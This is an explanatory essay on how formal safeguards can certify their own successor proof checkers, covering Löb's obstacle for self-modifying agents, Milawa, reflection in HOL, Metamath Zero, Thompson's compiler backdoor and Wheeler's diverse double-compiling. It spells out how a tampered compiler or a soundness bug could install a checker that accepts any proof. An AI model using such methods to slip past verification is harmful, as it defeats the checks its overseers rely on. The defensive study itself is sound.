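*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves gave two constructions for an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A controller that can never replace its approval mechanism doesn't have to justify a new one.

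Others think the obstacle comes from a poor definition of trust. In the discussion of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, one reader objects that adding the assumption that a system's logic is sound creates a new, larger system, which again can't prove its own soundness. The reply is that the successor doesn't need that assumption, only valid proofs in the original logic. This fits proof checkers well, because a kernel applies its rules without assuming they are sound, and the people who install it can judge whether they are.

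### Same rules, consistent rules, stronger rules

Certifying a successor can mean three different things, and the logical limit doesn't affect all of them.

| Task | Example | Can the old theory do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove that a new checker follows the same rules | A faster checker for the same logic | Yes |
| Prove that the rules are consistent | A proof in Lean's logic that Lean's logic never yields False | No, but a stronger theory may |
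| Justify stronger rules | Adding an axiom which states that the old rules are consistent | No, except for some additions that it can prove harmless if the old rules are consistent |

The first task is to give the old checker a proof that every statement the new checker accepts has a proof under the old rules. This proof is about the new checker's behavior and doesn't have to show that the statements are true. Carneiro's lean4lean is a candidate for such a proof.

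For the second task, logicians have to weaken the claim or strengthen the theory. Harrison did both in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. Inside HOL Light, he proved the consistency of its logic without the axiom that infinite sets exist. He then added an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets and proved the consistency of the full original logic. These proofs can help find mistakes in the rules, but someone who seriously doubted the logic would also doubt the proofs.

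For the third task, suppose T′ contains all of T and more. T cannot prove that T′ is consistent, because it would then have proved its own consistency too. It can sometimes prove "if T is consistent, so is T′", as Gödel showed for adding the axiom of choice to the other axioms of set theory. But if T′ proves that T is consistent, T cannot prove even the conditional, because T′ could then combine the two results to prove its own consistency.

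People therefore have to choose whether to adopt stronger rules, much as they choose a new specification, but they may not need to do so often. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) describes x86 machine code in a logic no stronger than Peano arithmetic, which dates from 1889. The reasons for replacing a base, such as a broken signature scheme or a discontinued chip, hardly ever require a stronger logic.

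### Keeping the old checker as referee

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the new checker if it writes out a full proof of each result and the old checker checks that proof. A bug in the new checker then can't let a false statement through. The old checker stays in the trusted base, so this approach suits a plan in which a small checker remains frozen on a virtual machine.

Primitive rules make proofs long. A modern system may prove in one step an equation that takes thousands of steps under primitive rules, and each of those steps has to be written out, stored and checked, so the checker's speed matters a great deal. The checker for *Metamath Zero*, a system by Mario Carneiro with very simple rules, verifies a library of more than 34,000 proofs in about a fifth of a second. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean can take over an hour to build their standard libraries, though Carneiro calls the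 comparison unfair.

This method also can't introduce stronger rules. A result that depends on a new axiom has no proof under the old rules, so the old checker will reject any proof of it that the new checker produces.

### Milawa's eleven levels

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa to avoid writing out long proofs. Moore writes in *Milawa* that the full proof does not have to be generated, because Davis proves that it exists. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) explain how the system grows from a small kernel into a powerful prover.

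The kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp, of which the first 800 form a simple proof checker called Level 1. A command named "switch" replaces the current checker with one that the user has defined. Before it does so, the kernel requires an accepted proof of the "fidelity claim", which is roughly

for every x: if the new checker accepts x, then some Level 1 proof has the same conclusion as x

One of Level 2's new rules derives "B or A" from "A or B". Level 1 has no such rule, but it can reach the same conclusion in two steps. It first derives "not A or A", which is always true. It then uses a rule that combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C", which becomes "B or A" when C is A. Davis wrote a function that builds this proof for any A and B, and proved that the function always works, so Level 2 can accept the rule as a single step. Level 2 has 26 such new rules, and the proof of its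 fidelity took up 1.7 gigabytes.

Level 2 then checks the fidelity proof for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, which accepts a whole sequence of automated proof tactics as one step. The table shows the size of one moderately difficult proof at several levels, measured in the ordered pairs that Lisp uses to build data.

| Level | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Construction failed after using more than 25 GB of memory | – |
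| 2 | 8.3 billion pairs | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | 4.3 billion | 89 minutes |
| 6 | 426 million | 46 minutes |
| 9 | 129 million | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 million | 3 minutes |

Adding levels doesn't weaken trust in Milawa, because every fidelity claim refers back to Level 1. If the Level 1 rules are sound, so are Levels 2 to 11, and the same would hold for a thousand more. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because Milawa never has to prove that its own rules are sound.

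Davis and Myreen proved separately in HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's, that Milawa can never prove "true equals false", however anyone uses the switch command. Their theorem covers Milawa's logic, its kernel, and Jitawa, the Lisp system of 8,200 x86 instructions that runs the kernel. The full run up to Level 11 took five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on an ordinary Lisp system. The guarantee still depends on HOL4, the processor model, the hardware, the operating system, and about 400 lines of C and assembly code that start the program.

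Such a chain has two weaknesses for a safeguard. A soundness bug in any checker along the chain would let an attacker prove a false fidelity claim and install a checker that accepts everything. Fixing the original bug wouldn't remove that checker, so engineers would have to rebuild the whole chain with the corrected version. The fidelity claim also doesn't require the new checker to accept any proofs. Davis and Myreen remark that a checker that rejects every proof would be perfectly safe, though not useful. In a safeguard, such a checker would block every later repair, so engineers also need to test that a successor accepts the stored proofs it should.

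### Reflection in higher-order logic

Milawa's successors can prove things faster but can't prove anything new. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar looked for a way to approve a successor on the grounds that whatever it proves is true. This relies on reflection, the step from "φ is provable" to "φ".

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself. If the replacement mechanism is fixed, the system can require a proof that the new version is safe and confirm by simple comparison that the mechanism is unchanged. Engineers then have to show only once that the proof checker is sound. If an update may change the mechanism too, each version has to justify the approvals of the next, which leads back to Löb's obstacle.

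To achieve reflection, Fallenstein and Kumar describe higher-order logic inside the HOL4 system and assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by collecting all the subsets of a set or by merging fewer, smaller sets. The assumption provides enough sets to give every statement of the inner logic a meaning. Their tool then proves that the inner statement means the same as the outer one, so whatever the inner logic proves is true outside it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the institute where Fallenstein worked, notes that Kumar had earlier needed to assume a whole model of set theory.

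The inner logic can't use the assumption that the outer logic needed. To trust proofs that assume n such cardinals, one inside the next, the outer logic has to assume n + 1. That looks like the countdown again, but Fallenstein and Kumar make the number of cardinals fall in step with the number of updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, will behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that

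for all t: L(t) → Safe(t, v)

Their reflection theorem states that if such a proof exists, then

for all t: L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)

The first version is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it could install is safe for t. So the first version needs L(t + 1), the next needs L(t), and each update uses one cardinal. Because the proofs hold for all t, every version can require the same form of proof from its successor, and nobody has to fix the number of updates in advance.

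This still requires L(t) to be true for every t, which would follow from a stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal. Set theorists often study this assumption but cannot prove it from the usual axioms. A safeguard that relied on it would replace a practical concern with a very abstract one. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool for producing the theorems and left its use in a real self-replacing system to future work. For most safeguards, their fixed mechanism with a one-time proof seems the better choice.

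### A checker that checks its own machine code

Metamath Zero has a more modest aim. Carneiro wants its checker to verify a proof about the bytes of the checker's own program. The theorem would state that if Linux loads these bytes on an x86 processor and the program reports success on a file, then every theorem in that file is provable from the file's axioms. This is a claim about following rules, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a proof, and Peano arithmetic is strong enough to express it.

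The design keeps the trusted part small. A readable text file contains the axioms and the theorems to be proved, and a separate binary file contains the proofs. The theorem allows the binary file to contain any bytes, so it would hold even if an attacker wrote them. A model of about 25 types of x86 instruction is enough for the checker's program. Users would still have to trust that model, the hardware, Linux's separation between programs, and the screen that shows the text file.

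The theorem was not yet complete in Carneiro's dissertation, also called *Metamath Zero*. Carneiro also concedes there that a checker's approval of itself is no more convincing than a suspect's claim to be honest. It is useful only if a person also reads the short program, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes.

Carneiro chose to end the proof at machine code instead of extending it down to the circuits. All chips with the same instruction set can share a proof about machine code, but a proof about one chip design would be useless to anyone with a different chip. The same reasoning applies to a long-lived safeguard, though the safeguard will need a new proof if the instruction set disappears.

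Metamath Zero takes its axioms as part of the input. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), about a project to build a new checker for the same format, points out that adding another proof system takes only a declaration and no change to trusted code. A later generation could therefore adopt stronger axioms and keep the old program. Carneiro also suggests that systems with different logics could certify one another. If the new base can translate the old base's proofs, it can reuse an existing proof that a checker is correct.

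### A fault that the source code doesn't show

All these proofs assume that the program on the computer is the one that people examined. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how this assumption can fail.

Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so engineers use the old compiler to build the next one. Thompson's attack begins with two additions to a compiler's source code. The first makes the compiler insert a secret password when it translates the program that checks passwords. The second makes it insert both additions when it translates a compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes the additions from the source. Anyone who uses the tampered compiler to rebuild it from the clean source gets another tampered compiler.

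A compiler could sabotage a proof checker by recognising the kernel's source code and adding an instruction to accept any proof containing a certain marker. Every later version would inherit the fault. Reading the source would not reveal it, and a proof about the source would be correct but would not cover the compiled program. Proofs about machine code, such as those for Jitawa and Candle, cover the program that runs. But a tampered checker might accept a false proof about itself, so engineers have to check those proofs with a tool that the suspect compiler did not build.

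### Wheeler's second compiler

In 2005 David A. Wheeler described diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack. It requires the source code of a compiler, a suspect program A that was supposedly built from that code, and an unrelated compiler B.

1. They compile the source code with B. The result, X, consists of different instructions from A, because B translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
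2. They compile the same source code with X and call the result Y.
3. They compile the source code with A and compare the result with Y, bit by bit.

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling checks whether a compiler, A, inserts hidden faults into the programs it builds. A second compiler builds X from A's source code, and X then compiles the same source to produce Y. If A has no hidden fault, it should also produce Y from that source, because A and X do the same job. If A inserts a fault, its output will differ from Y, because X was built from clean source code by a compiler unaffected by the attack. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

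B may be slow and have bugs in features that this source code doesn't use, because it only has to translate this one program correctly and not contain the same trap. The comparison can fail for innocent reasons, for example if the compiler writes the current time into its output. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but not that the source code is correct, so people still have to read it or prove something about it. They must also trust the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the results.

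The test is easier to pass on to later generations than a promise that nobody has tampered with anything. A safeguard's maintainers could write a simple new compiler every century or so and repeat the comparison, and to evade detection an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in compilers that nobody had yet written.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Engineers can also stop relying on inherited compilers and rebuild everything from a program small enough to check by hand. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a version of Linux, announced that they could build their collection of more than 22,000 software packages from a 357-byte seed.

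The seed only reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, such as 4F, and writes the corresponding bytes. Someone with a processor manual can work through its few instructions in an afternoon. The developers use the seed to build a slightly more convenient translator from commented source text, then an assembler, then a compiler for a small part of C, and, after several more compilers, a modern GCC. Each stage has source code that people can read, so the chain does not rely on an existing compiler binary that could contain a hidden fault.

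The Guix build still needed an existing Linux kernel to run on and a ready-made program to direct it. The source code for the later stages runs to millions of lines, which nobody has read in full. But if engineers wrote a 400-line proof-checking kernel in a very simple language, they could stop after the first few stages and have only some thousands of lines to read.

Such a seed would also help after a long interruption. If every working compiler were lost or suspect, people could type in a few hundred bytes and start again from printed source code. They would have to rewrite the seed for whatever processor they had, and a tampered processor could still corrupt the result. To guard against that, they could build the same checker for the same target machine on two processors of unrelated design and compare the results, which should be identical to the last bit.
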